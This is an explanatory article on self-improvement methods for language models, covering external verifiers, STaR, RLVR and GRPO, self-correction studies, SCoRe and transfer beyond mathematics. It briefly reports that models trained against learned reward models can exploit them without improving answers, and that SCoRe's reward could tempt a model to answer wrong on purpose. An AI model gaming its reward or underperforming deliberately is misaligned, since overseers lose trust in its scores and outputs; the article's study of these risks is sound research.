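# Self-improvement in language models: external verifiers and transfer beyond mathematics

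## How a model can be improved with its own output

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how probable each next token is. Developers first train the model to predict text that people wrote. Self-improvement methods add a stage in which the model revises, or learns from, its own text. One reason to do this is that expert-written solutions are expensive, and few people can write them for very hard problems. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, which is that human feedback may carry little new information as a model approaches human level in a field. The paper counts a process as self-improvement if it runs repeatedly without people annotating or correcting outputs along the way, and it explicitly allows outside components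 such as teacher models and automatic checkers. "Self" here means that the model supplies the answers, whether or not it also judges them.

### The loop

The loop has four steps. First, the model generates one or more candidate answers to a problem. Second, a check accepts, rejects or scores each candidate. Third, either the model receives these results as feedback and writes a revised answer, or a training program uses them to change the weights so that answers like the accepted ones become more probable. Fourth, the model is tested on new problems, because a model that has gone through the same thousand problems thirty times may score higher on them through memory alone.

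In self-correction, a model revises a single answer. Self-training updates the model's weights using its own outputs, so it affects every later answer.

People often conflate three claims about such loops. The first is that a model can correct its own answer without outside information, which is called intrinsic self-correction. The second is that a model can learn from its own outputs. The third and boldest is that what it learns carries over to other tasks, so that training on algebra problems, for example, also helps it write better computer programs. Researchers call a gain transfer when it appears outside the training distribution, meaning the kinds of problem, format and difficulty that the model trained on.

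Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. A model may be very bad at finding the mistake in a particular answer and still learn a lot from ten thousand answers sorted into right and wrong using an answer key. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback, while training on sorted answers has worked repeatedly since 2022.

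### What can check an answer

The verifier is whatever decides whether an output counts as correct. The simplest kind is a program that extracts the final answer from the model's text, usually a number or a short expression, and compares it with an answer key. The program doesn't check the reasoning that came before the answer.

An answer key is of little use for checking computer programs, because many different programs can do the same job. Unit tests instead run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. For instance, a function that adds one to every number in a list might be given 1, 2, 3 and must return 2, 3, 4. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Passing the tests is good evidence that a program is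 correct, but not proof, because tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

Proof checkers are stricter. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, the user writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows by its rules, so it rejects gaps that a human referee might overlook. However, it does not check whether the formal statement matches the theorem its author had in mind.

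All of these are external verifiers, because the verdict does not come from the model being improved. A language model can also act as a judge. It reads a problem and a proposed solution, usually writes out some reasoning, and then gives a verdict. The judge is external if it is a different model from the one being improved. The model's own confidence takes the fewest resources to obtain. Developers can measure it by the probability the model gave to its answer, or by how often the same answer recurs over many attempts.

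How much the choice matters is visible in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. With one attempt per problem, a version of their model Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval. They then generated 100 programs per problem and picked one. Picking the program with the highest average log-probability, a measure of the model's confidence, raised the figure to 44.5%. Picking one that passed the unit tests raised it to 77.5%. (The comparison flatters the unit tests somewhat, since the same tests define what counts as solved.)

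These methods help largely because checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes seconds. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses factorisation as an example of this "verification asymmetry". An experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) showed that language models can have the same asymmetry. Small models were trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. The models accurately told correct cycles from incorrect ones but could not produce a single correct cycle.

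The advantage of judging answers over generating them has limits. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers on 12 benchmarks and found that the judges recognised correct answers less reliably on harder problems. Mistakes by stronger models were also harder to detect than mistakes by weaker ones. In a self-improvement loop, a judge that stays the same may therefore miss more mistakes as the model gets stronger. Someone also has to build the verifier, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that the advantage doesn't help with this, because writing a specification of correctness means generating it from scratch, and only applying it is judgment.

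### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

The most direct way to train on verdicts is to fine-tune the model (train it further) on only the accepted answers. For language models that reason in words, the method goes back to *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which adapted it from expert iteration, an earlier reinforcement learning technique.

They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and for most tasks about ten example problems with written-out reasoning. GPT-J imitated the examples and wrote reasoning and an answer for each question in a large training set. A filter kept the responses whose final answer matched the key. The researchers fine-tuned the model on those, used the improved model to answer the questions again, and repeated the cycle until performance levelled off. (Each round of fine-tuning began from the original GPT-J, to avoid overfitting.)

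A loop like this eventually stops improving the model, because problems the model never solves add nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues worked around this with a step they called rationalization. They gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and then deleted the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer alone.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, the loop raised accuracy from 36.6% with the example problems alone to 72.5%. Fine-tuning GPT-J to answer directly, without reasoning, reached 60.0%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the loop raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct fine-tuning.

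The filter also let bad reasoning through. A random guess on a five-choice question is right about a fifth of the time, and checking only the final answer can't distinguish a lucky guess from sound reasoning. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied answers to get more training data, they got more correct answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. The starting model also needs some ability. The older GPT-2 was too weak to improve this way, even on arithmetic.

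Later work calls the basic procedure rejection sampling fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared a version that takes all its samples from the starting model with one that keeps sampling from the model as it changes. The two performed similarly early in training, but the second was clearly better later. Both versions discard rejected answers, so the model learns nothing from them.

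### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning uses the failures too. Each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less so. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check of each output determines the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, introduced the name. Earlier methods mostly used a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The Tulu 3 recipe replaced it with a fixed verification function that gave 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It also penalized the model for drifting too far from the starting model.

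A bare reward of 1 or 0 says nothing about how surprising a success is. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, gets that information by having the model answer the same problem several times and comparing the answers with each other. The advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r) + \varepsilon}$$

where r_i is the reward of that answer, the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group, and ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable when the standard deviation is near zero. A positive advantage pushes the probability of an answer up, a negative one pushes it down, and every token in the answer gets the same push. *Structure Over Scale* (2026), from November 2026, still uses the formula in this form, with rewards of 1 and 0.

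If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Ignoring ε, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, and each correct answer has three times the weight of a wrong one because correct answers are rarer. With six correct answers, the advantages would be +0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for each wrong one.

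If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that the model solves the problem and G is the number of answers in the group. At p = 0.05 and G = 8, the probability is about 66%. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, the paper estimates that 44% of groups of eight give no training signal. RLVR therefore has the weakness that rationalization was meant to repair, and the model also learns nothing from problems it has already mastered.

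Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied the method at scale. They trained a base model on its own answers, 16 per question, with no human-written reasoning to imitate. The model received a reward for correct answers. To check correctness, they used a rule to compare final answers to mathematics problems with the key, and ran programs on test cases. They gave equal weight to a second reward for following the required format. The model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy during training on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students.

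That is strong evidence for learning, but such experiments show less clearly whether the gains carry over to other tasks. In *Tulu 3*, RLVR on mathematics and on instructions with checkable constraints raised the smaller model's GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6%, but its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by half a point. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning on questions from just two mathematics collections improved scores on every benchmark in the evaluation, but those benchmarks were also mathematical, so the result shows transfer only to fairly similar tasks.

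### Counting successes with pass@k

Single-attempt accuracy can hide the difference between a model that solves a problem once in ten tries and one that never solves it, because both will usually fail on a single try. Only the first model produces correct answers that can be used for training. The measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, shows this difference.

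One could estimate it by drawing k answers and looking, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain no correct answer. With n = 10, c = 1 and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five answers, and 126 of them leave out the correct one, so pass@5 is 0.5. A benchmark score is the average pass@k over all problems. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.41 for the same data. Chen and colleagues show that it is biased, and on average it is too low.

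Training can affect pass@1 and pass@k differently. The reinforcement learning in *DeepSeekMath* improved the accuracy of majority votes but did not change pass@k, and researchers still disagree about what such results imply about whether models gain new abilities.

### Why mathematics became the main training ground

Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well. Many problems have one short answer that a program can check instantly against a key and that a model is unlikely to guess, as it could on a five-option multiple-choice question. Large collections of problems with answers already existed. *Tulu 3* took 7,473 training problems from GSM8K and 7,500 from MATH, a set of competition problems, and needed no new annotation for either. The difficulty ranges from primary school to olympiad level, so developers can usually find problems that a given model solves some of the time,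 which group-relative methods need.

Other fields with good verifiers are harder to work with. Checking a program means running it, so Chen and colleagues had to build a sealed environment to keep untrusted code from doing damage. Guo and colleagues write that slow evaluation kept them from using reinforcement learning extensively on software engineering, where their model improved little. For formal proof, someone must first translate the problems into a language such as Lean, as Zelikman and colleagues pointed out in 2022.

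No fixed rule can score writing or open-ended advice, and a model trained against a learned reward model can find shortcuts that raise its score without improving its answers. Guo and colleagues therefore avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was correspondingly limited at writing and open-domain questions. To train its successor, DeepSeek-R1, they added human-annotated data and reward models trained on preferences. They used these reward models for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because with longer use the model risked learning to exploit them.

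## Revising an answer without outside feedback

Intrinsic self-correction is the simplest of these loops because nobody has to tell the model whether its first answer was right. But a model that can't reliably spot its mistakes may also change answers that were already right.

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly. When it revises, it breaks a share *b* of its right answers and fixes a share *f* of its wrong ones. Its accuracy afterwards is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f, so revision helps only if

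$$(1-a)f > ab$$

At a = 0.8 and b = 0.05, revision spoils 4 answers in every 100 and there are 20 wrong ones to fix, so *f* must exceed 0.2 for accuracy to improve. With the same *b*, this threshold rises with the model's initial accuracy, from 5% of mistakes for a model that starts at 50% to 95% for one that starts at 95%.

If a model ignores its first answer and tries again with the same accuracy, then b = 1 − a and f = a, and the two sides of the condition are equal. Revision therefore raises accuracy only if it does better than a fresh attempt.

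### Early tests with prompts alone

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested models that are now several generations old. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again using the review, with at most two rounds of revision. GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 questions from GSM8K, 1,221 from CommonsenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. To save money, the other models answered samples of 200 questions from each of the first two datasets and 100 from HotpotQA.

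Earlier papers had reported large gains from having models revise their own answers, but the experimenters had used the answer key (oracle labels) to stop the revision loop as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without these labels and found that the gains depended on them.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
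| GPT-3.5, key decides when to stop | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-3.5, two rounds without the key | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, key decides when to stop | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4, two rounds without the key | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

When the answer key decides when to stop, the model never revises a right answer, so *b* is zero and accuracy can only rise. On multiple-choice questions, even random guessing would raise accuracy enough to look like skill. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing among the untried ones would fix half of the wrong answers within two rounds. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

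Without the answer key, revision sometimes lowered accuracy sharply. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonsenseQA after one round, so it must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems biases it towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time, but when it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than the reverse. Even with the best of three wordings of the request, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly, from 91.5% for its first answers to 91.0%.

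Revision also takes more calls to the model, three for one round and five for two. The same calls could instead produce independent answers for a majority vote, a method known as self-consistency. Huang and colleagues compared voting with multi-agent debate, a relative of self-correction in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers, using the same number of responses for each. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 scored 76.7%. Debate scored 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, while voting scored 85.3% and 88.2%. They did not run this comparison for a single model revising its own work, but that had already done worse than one unrevised answer.

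They also traced one improvement from revision to a poor starting prompt. In a text-generation task from an earlier paper, the revision instructions described the requirements more fully than the original prompt had. When they put the full requirements in the original prompt, first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the wider literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and turned such problems into rules for a fair test. The first answer must be the best the model can produce with the information available during revision. The revision process must not use anything that would be missing in practice, such as the answer key. A paper claiming that revision is the best method must compare it with strong alternatives, which many papers did not do.

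By those rules, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone makes models correct themselves on general tasks. It did work on unusually favourable tasks, such as those whose answers split into parts the model can check separately. Models also corrected themselves when given reliable external feedback or fine-tuned on large amounts of data. They concluded that feedback was the bottleneck, because models could often use a good critique but could not write one.

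### Newer models

Later results are more favourable, though harder to interpret. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presented CorrectBench, a comparison of 11 correction methods on seven datasets, with the results for most methods averaged over several models. One intrinsic method, Chain-of-Verification, has the model write and answer questions that check its draft. It raised accuracy from 86.5% to 92.2% on GSM8K and from 75.1% to 79.3% on MATH. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer, did about as well. Reflexion lost 19 points on GSM8K when the researchers removed its external tools.

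Step-by-step reasoning alone explains some of the gain. Telling the models to reason this way raised GSM8K accuracy to 92.0%, almost the same as Chain-of-Verification, although accuracy on MATH fell to 72.6%. The benchmark has no majority-vote baseline, and it uses only about 100 questions per dataset, without error bars on the main results. Its largest gain, from 18.6% to 40.7% with Self-Refine, is on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA normally offers four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The lower starting score suggests trouble with answer formats as much as with science.

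In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers on three difficult datasets and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision improves the accuracy of any model that gets less than about 84% of its first answers right. With a method that searches external sources for evidence, the rates were 47.1% and 4.5%, which raises the threshold to about 91%.

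For reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, Tie and colleagues conclude that extra revision adds little and takes more time. They suggest that such models already check their work while producing the first answer. Their conclusion rests mainly on DeepSeek-V3, whose scores barely moved. They class it as a reasoning model because its training drew on DeepSeek-R1, though it is closer to an ordinary chat model. QwQ-32B, a more typical reasoning model, improved on most datasets. But its initial scores, 63.4% on GSM8K and 19.9% on HumanEval, were low enough to suggest that revision was partly repairing unfinished or badly formatted answers.

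Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested more recent models and reported how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. One task, Boolean satisfiability (SAT), asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding such values can be very hard, but the model can easily check a proposed set by substituting the values and seeing whether every clause holds. Other tasks included multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The table converts their counts into the rates used in the break-even condition.

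| Model and task | First answers right | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Fix rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 0.5% | 68% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 20.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 27% | 16% | 14% |

On SAT, the models find and repair their errors. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points even though it abandoned 77% of its correct answers. Its score rose only because it had so few correct answers to lose, and the gain was not statistically significant. Reporting only that revision improved accuracy would hide the difference between these results.

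How easily a model can check an answer seems to explain much of the difference. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easily answers to each BBEH subtask can be checked, and the ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from revision. When there is nothing definite to check, a model may revise without good reason. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored slightly worse. This study has no majority-vote baseline either, so it doesn't show that revision was the best use of the extra computation.

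### Why imitating corrections fails

Training might make a model good at revising if prompting doesn't. The obvious approach is to fine-tune the model on examples of successful corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH before developing their own method, SCoRe.

Before this training, the model got 52.6% of problems right at first and 41.4% after revision. The researchers first used a version of STaR. They had the model answer many problems and revise its answers, kept the cases in which a wrong answer became right, and trained on those. Revision then lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, more than before, because the training included no examples of leaving a right answer alone. When the researchers added examples in which both answers were right, revision produced a net gain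 of only 0.4 points.

Their other dataset paired a wrong answer with a correct answer to the same problem. Training on it gave a gain of 1.8 points. When they added pairs in which both answers were correct, revision no longer changed the model's accuracy, which was 55.0% before and after.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. First, the model learns to correct a fixed collection of old mistakes, but training changes the mistakes it makes. During fine-tuning on the paired data, the model got better at repairing the original model's first answers and worse at repairing its own. Second, the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it with few or no edits, which they call behaviour collapse.

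Fresh data solves only the first problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own current answers improved both attempts but did not widen the gap between them. On the training problems, giving a good first answer and leaving it unchanged earns as much reward as correcting a bad one, and it is easier to learn.

### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe makes the easy solution less attractive. In the first stage, training rewards only the second answer and holds the first close to what the original model would have written. For a problem *x* with first answer *y₁*, second answer *y₂* and correct answer *y\**, it maximises the average of

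$$r(y_2, y^*) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second term measures how far the trained model's first-answer probabilities have drifted from the original model's, and a larger β penalizes drift more heavily. Since the model can't raise its reward by improving the first answer, it has to learn to make useful changes in the second.

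The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the reward for the second, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers. With α = 2, for example, going from wrong to right earns 3 in total, staying right earns 2, staying wrong earns 0 and going from right to wrong earns −1. Without the bonus, going from right to wrong would earn 1, the same as going from wrong to right.

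A model could score higher on these totals by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. That does not seem to have happened on MATH, where first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. Revision then raised accuracy to 64.4%, a gain of 4.4 points.

Training improved the net effect of revision on accuracy by 15.6 percentage points, and 14.4 of those came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Before training, revision corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all problems and made right answers wrong on 15.8%. After training, the figures were 5.8% and 1.4%.

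The practical benefit is also smaller than 15.6 points. Kumar and colleagues trained a comparison model with reinforcement learning on single answers only, and its first answers reached 61.8% accuracy. SCoRe's revised answers beat that by 2.6 points. They also compared revision with voting, allowing 32 solutions per problem for each. A vote among independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while 16 attempts followed by one revision of each raised it by 10.5 points.

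For programming, they trained a separate model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and tested it on HumanEval. After training, revision raised its score from 52.4% to 64.6%, a gain of 12.2 points, compared with 3.0 points before training. Of the 164 programs, revision fixed 25 and broke 5. HumanEval also asks for short Python functions, so this is transfer to new problems within programming.

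The same experiment shows the limits of imitation. A model trained on pairs of wrong and right programs repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, close to SCoRe's 60.6%, but its score fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own work.

### Why reinforcement learning can teach a model when to revise

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and similar models began to check and revise their reasoning during reinforcement learning, without examples of how to do it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, explain this by splitting the model's behaviour into two skills. One is producing a candidate answer, which is correct with probability *s*. The other is deciding whether to stop. The model accepts a right answer with probability *c*, and rejects a wrong one and tries again with probability *w*. If these stay constant from one try to the next, then

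$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{s\,c}{1-\left[s(1-c)+(1-s)\,w\right]}$$

The numerator is the chance that a try produces a right answer and the model accepts it. The term in square brackets is the chance that the model tries again. If half of a model's tries are right (s = 0.5) and it always keeps right answers, it reaches 67% accuracy when it rejects half of its wrong answers and stays at 50% when it rejects none.

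Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, one with reinforcement learning and the other by fine-tuning on worked examples that included reflection. They then tested both on problems of other sizes. On three-digit by three-digit problems, the reinforcement learning version scored 98% and the fine-tuned version scored 96%. On three-digit by seven-digit problems, the reinforcement learning version scored 72% and the fine-tuned version scored 4%.

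The models differed most in *w*. As the problems grew, the reinforcement-learning model's candidate answers became much less accurate, but it still rejected 40 to 60% of the wrong ones. The fine-tuned model kept accepting right answers, but its rejection rate for wrong answers fell towards zero.

Their explanation is mathematical. In reinforcement learning, the reward for the whole response applies equally to the text of each attempt and to the decision to continue. Imitation, they argue, resembles a penalty summed over every token, and because an attempt may have hundreds of tokens, its text far outweighs the decision. This seems incomplete, since attempts also have more tokens than decisions in reinforcement learning. It may be enough to say that reward reinforces the decisions that led to a correct answer, while imitation trains the model to write "let me recompute" wherever the phrase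 appeared in the examples.

Other work supports this finding. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kang and colleagues, who varied the share of error-correcting reflections in their fine-tuning data from 0% to 100%. Whatever the share, the resulting models turned a wrong answer into a right one only about 4 to 6% of the time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed to produce useful revisions in SCoRe, which is a reason not to credit reinforcement learning as such. The set-up may explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues always asked for exactly two answers, so repeating the first was a safe strategy, whereas the model in the multiplication experiment chose whether to try again. Multiplication is also a narrow test, with 100 problems of each size, and Zhao and colleagues identified the model's decisions by looking for phrases such as "I made a mistake".

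### Does the skill carry over from mathematics?

*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to alternate between solving a mathematics problem and checking the solution until they judged it correct. For the main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first of two training stages used 3,111 examples. Each example contained up to three of the model's own failed attempts, each followed by a written check, and then a correct solution with a check that accepted it. GPT-4 wrote the checks, and the researchers discarded those that reached the wrong verdict. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for a correct final answer. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after the first stage and 84.4% after the second.

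They then tested the model on four kinds of task that it had not trained on.

| Accuracy (%) | Before | After both stages | Same base, standard instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (formal logic) | 37.9 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| CRUXEval (reasoning about given code) | 40.8 | 50.9 | 28.0 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 61.1 | 90.8 | 81.2 |
| MMLU-Pro STEM (science and engineering) | 46.0 | 50.0 | 44.7 |

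Ma and colleagues conclude that verifying and correcting are general thinking skills, but their experiment doesn't show that correction caused the gains. The model before S2R training had no training in following instructions, so almost any good fine-tuning might have helped it. The standard instruction-tuned version, which did not go through S2R, matched the S2R model on FOLIO and achieved about two-thirds of the gain on StrategyQA. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, another reinforcement-learning model with the same base, scored 50.0% on CRUXEval and beat S2R on MMLU-Pro STEM with 53.7%.

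The researchers ran a better control, but only for mathematics. They fine-tuned the same base model on an equal number of long solutions from a stronger reasoning model. The resulting model scored 80.2% on the MATH problems, close to the 81.6% from S2R's first stage. To separate a correction skill from a general gain, they would have needed to run that control on the four other tasks and report accuracy there before and after each revision. In mathematics they measured revision directly, and reinforcement learning made the model fix more wrong answers and change fewer right answers to wrong ones.

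Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Learning from Failures*. Their method, CIPO, adds correction practice to GRPO. The model receives its own earlier attempt, usually a failed one, and earns a reward for producing a correct solution. It loses reward for turning a right answer into a wrong one. Removing this penalty lowered average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 64.4% to 57.4%, the largest drop from removing any part of the method.

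Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with plain GRPO and with CIPO, then tested how well each version corrected answers in other fields. CIPO scored 92.7% on symbolic tasks, compared with 89.8% for plain GRPO, and 74.5% on algorithmic tasks, compared with 72.3%. On commonsense questions, neither did better than the untrained model, which scored 49.1%. Since both versions were trained on mathematics, the differences of two to three points are better evidence for a transferable correction skill than the much larger S2R gains. But these differences are small and appear only on tasks that, like mathematics, have a definite procedure.

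All three training methods also depend on outside information. The finished model revises its answers without being told whether they are correct, but during training an answer key or a set of tests determined every reward. Their results show that training with an external verifier can enable a model to revise alone, but not that a model can learn to revise from its own judgment.

None of these studies tests whether self-correction learned from mathematics helps a model write complete programs or prove theorems in Lean, and no such test appears to exist in the literature. The CRUXEval results come closest, but that benchmark only covers existing code. Ren and colleagues measured program writing and debugging, but with a different model that they had trained on code. Kumar and colleagues also used separate models for mathematics and code. Work on repairing programs from test output, or proofs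 from Lean's error messages, doesn't test this either, because it relies on outside feedback.

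## Training on the model's own verdicts

If a model also judges its own answers during training, the developer needs to supply only problems, not an answer key. Training then favours the answers the model accepts. How well this works depends on how much better those answers are than the ones it rejects.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this difference a formal definition. Let u(x, y) be 1 if *y* is a correct answer to problem *x* and 0 otherwise. The accuracy of a model *f* is then

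$$J(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim f(\cdot\mid x)}\,[u(x,y)]$$

The model also gives each answer a score of its own, û(x, y), and a function *w* turns the score into a weight. In a simple filter, the weight is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. Reweighting the model's answers gives a new distribution, and the generation-verification gap is the accuracy it gains:

$$f_w(y\mid x) \propto f(y\mid x)\, w\big(\hat u(x,y)\big), \qquad \text{gap}(f) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

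Fine-tuning on accepted answers trains *f* to match *f_w*, so the gap is how much one round would improve the model if the match were perfect.

Suppose a model gets 40% of its attempts at a problem right, and accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 24 points over the 40% for all attempts. A mediocre judge is therefore enough to produce a gap, if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The gap is zero if the judge accepts both equally often, or if the model never solves the problem, however good the judge.

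Song and colleagues found that the gap depended heavily on the task. On GSM8K it was generally larger for larger models. They write that small models gained nothing, but their own figures only partly support this. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap was close to zero, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact has no independent way to check it. On Sudoku only the largest models had a positive gap. Checking a filled-in grid is easy in principle, but the model has to apply the rules reliably.

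They also defined a relative gap, which divides the gain by the share of attempts that were wrong. In the example, it is 24/60, or 40%. For pretrained models, the relative gap rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining, but instruction-trained models did not always follow this pattern.

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. If the judge in the example made its mistakes at random, a second round would raise accuracy from 64% to about 83% and a third to about 93%. Improvement that stops early suggests that the judge keeps accepting the same wrong answers, which training then makes more common. The models' answers also became less varied over the rounds. Filtering with true labels prevented this, so training on the model's own text was not enough to cause it, and the model's verdicts seem to have been the cause.

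### A model of saturation

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict where such a loop stops. They measured a model's uncertainty about an answer as the negative log-probability it gives that answer, so lower values are better. Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average for a single sampled answer. Verifier uncertainty, U_v, is the average for an answer the model selects from 16 samples. To select it, the model discards the answers it scores poorly and takes the remaining one with the lowest uncertainty per token.

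The model assumes that the gap between them, G = U_s − U_v, drives both down, with the solver improving faster:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha(kG-b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta(kG-b), \qquad \alpha > \beta$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives an equation for the gap alone, whose solution is

$$G(t) = G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}, \qquad G_\infty = \frac{b}{k}$$

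The gap therefore closes by the same fraction in each unit of time, and most of the improvement comes early. The gap can also stop closing before it reaches zero, so the selected answers may still be better than typical ones when the model has stopped learning from them. In total, solver uncertainty falls by α/(α − β) times as much as the gap closes. If α = 2β, for instance, the solver improves by twice that amount, because the verifier has improved too. A model that starts with a larger gap should end up better.

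Sun and colleagues trained small models for ten epochs (passes through the training problems). Exponential curves fitted the uncertainties well, with R² above 0.9 for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. That model's accuracy on the training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. Sun and colleagues also compared three versions of a one-billion-parameter model. A version already trained with reinforcement learning improved much more slowly than one without it.

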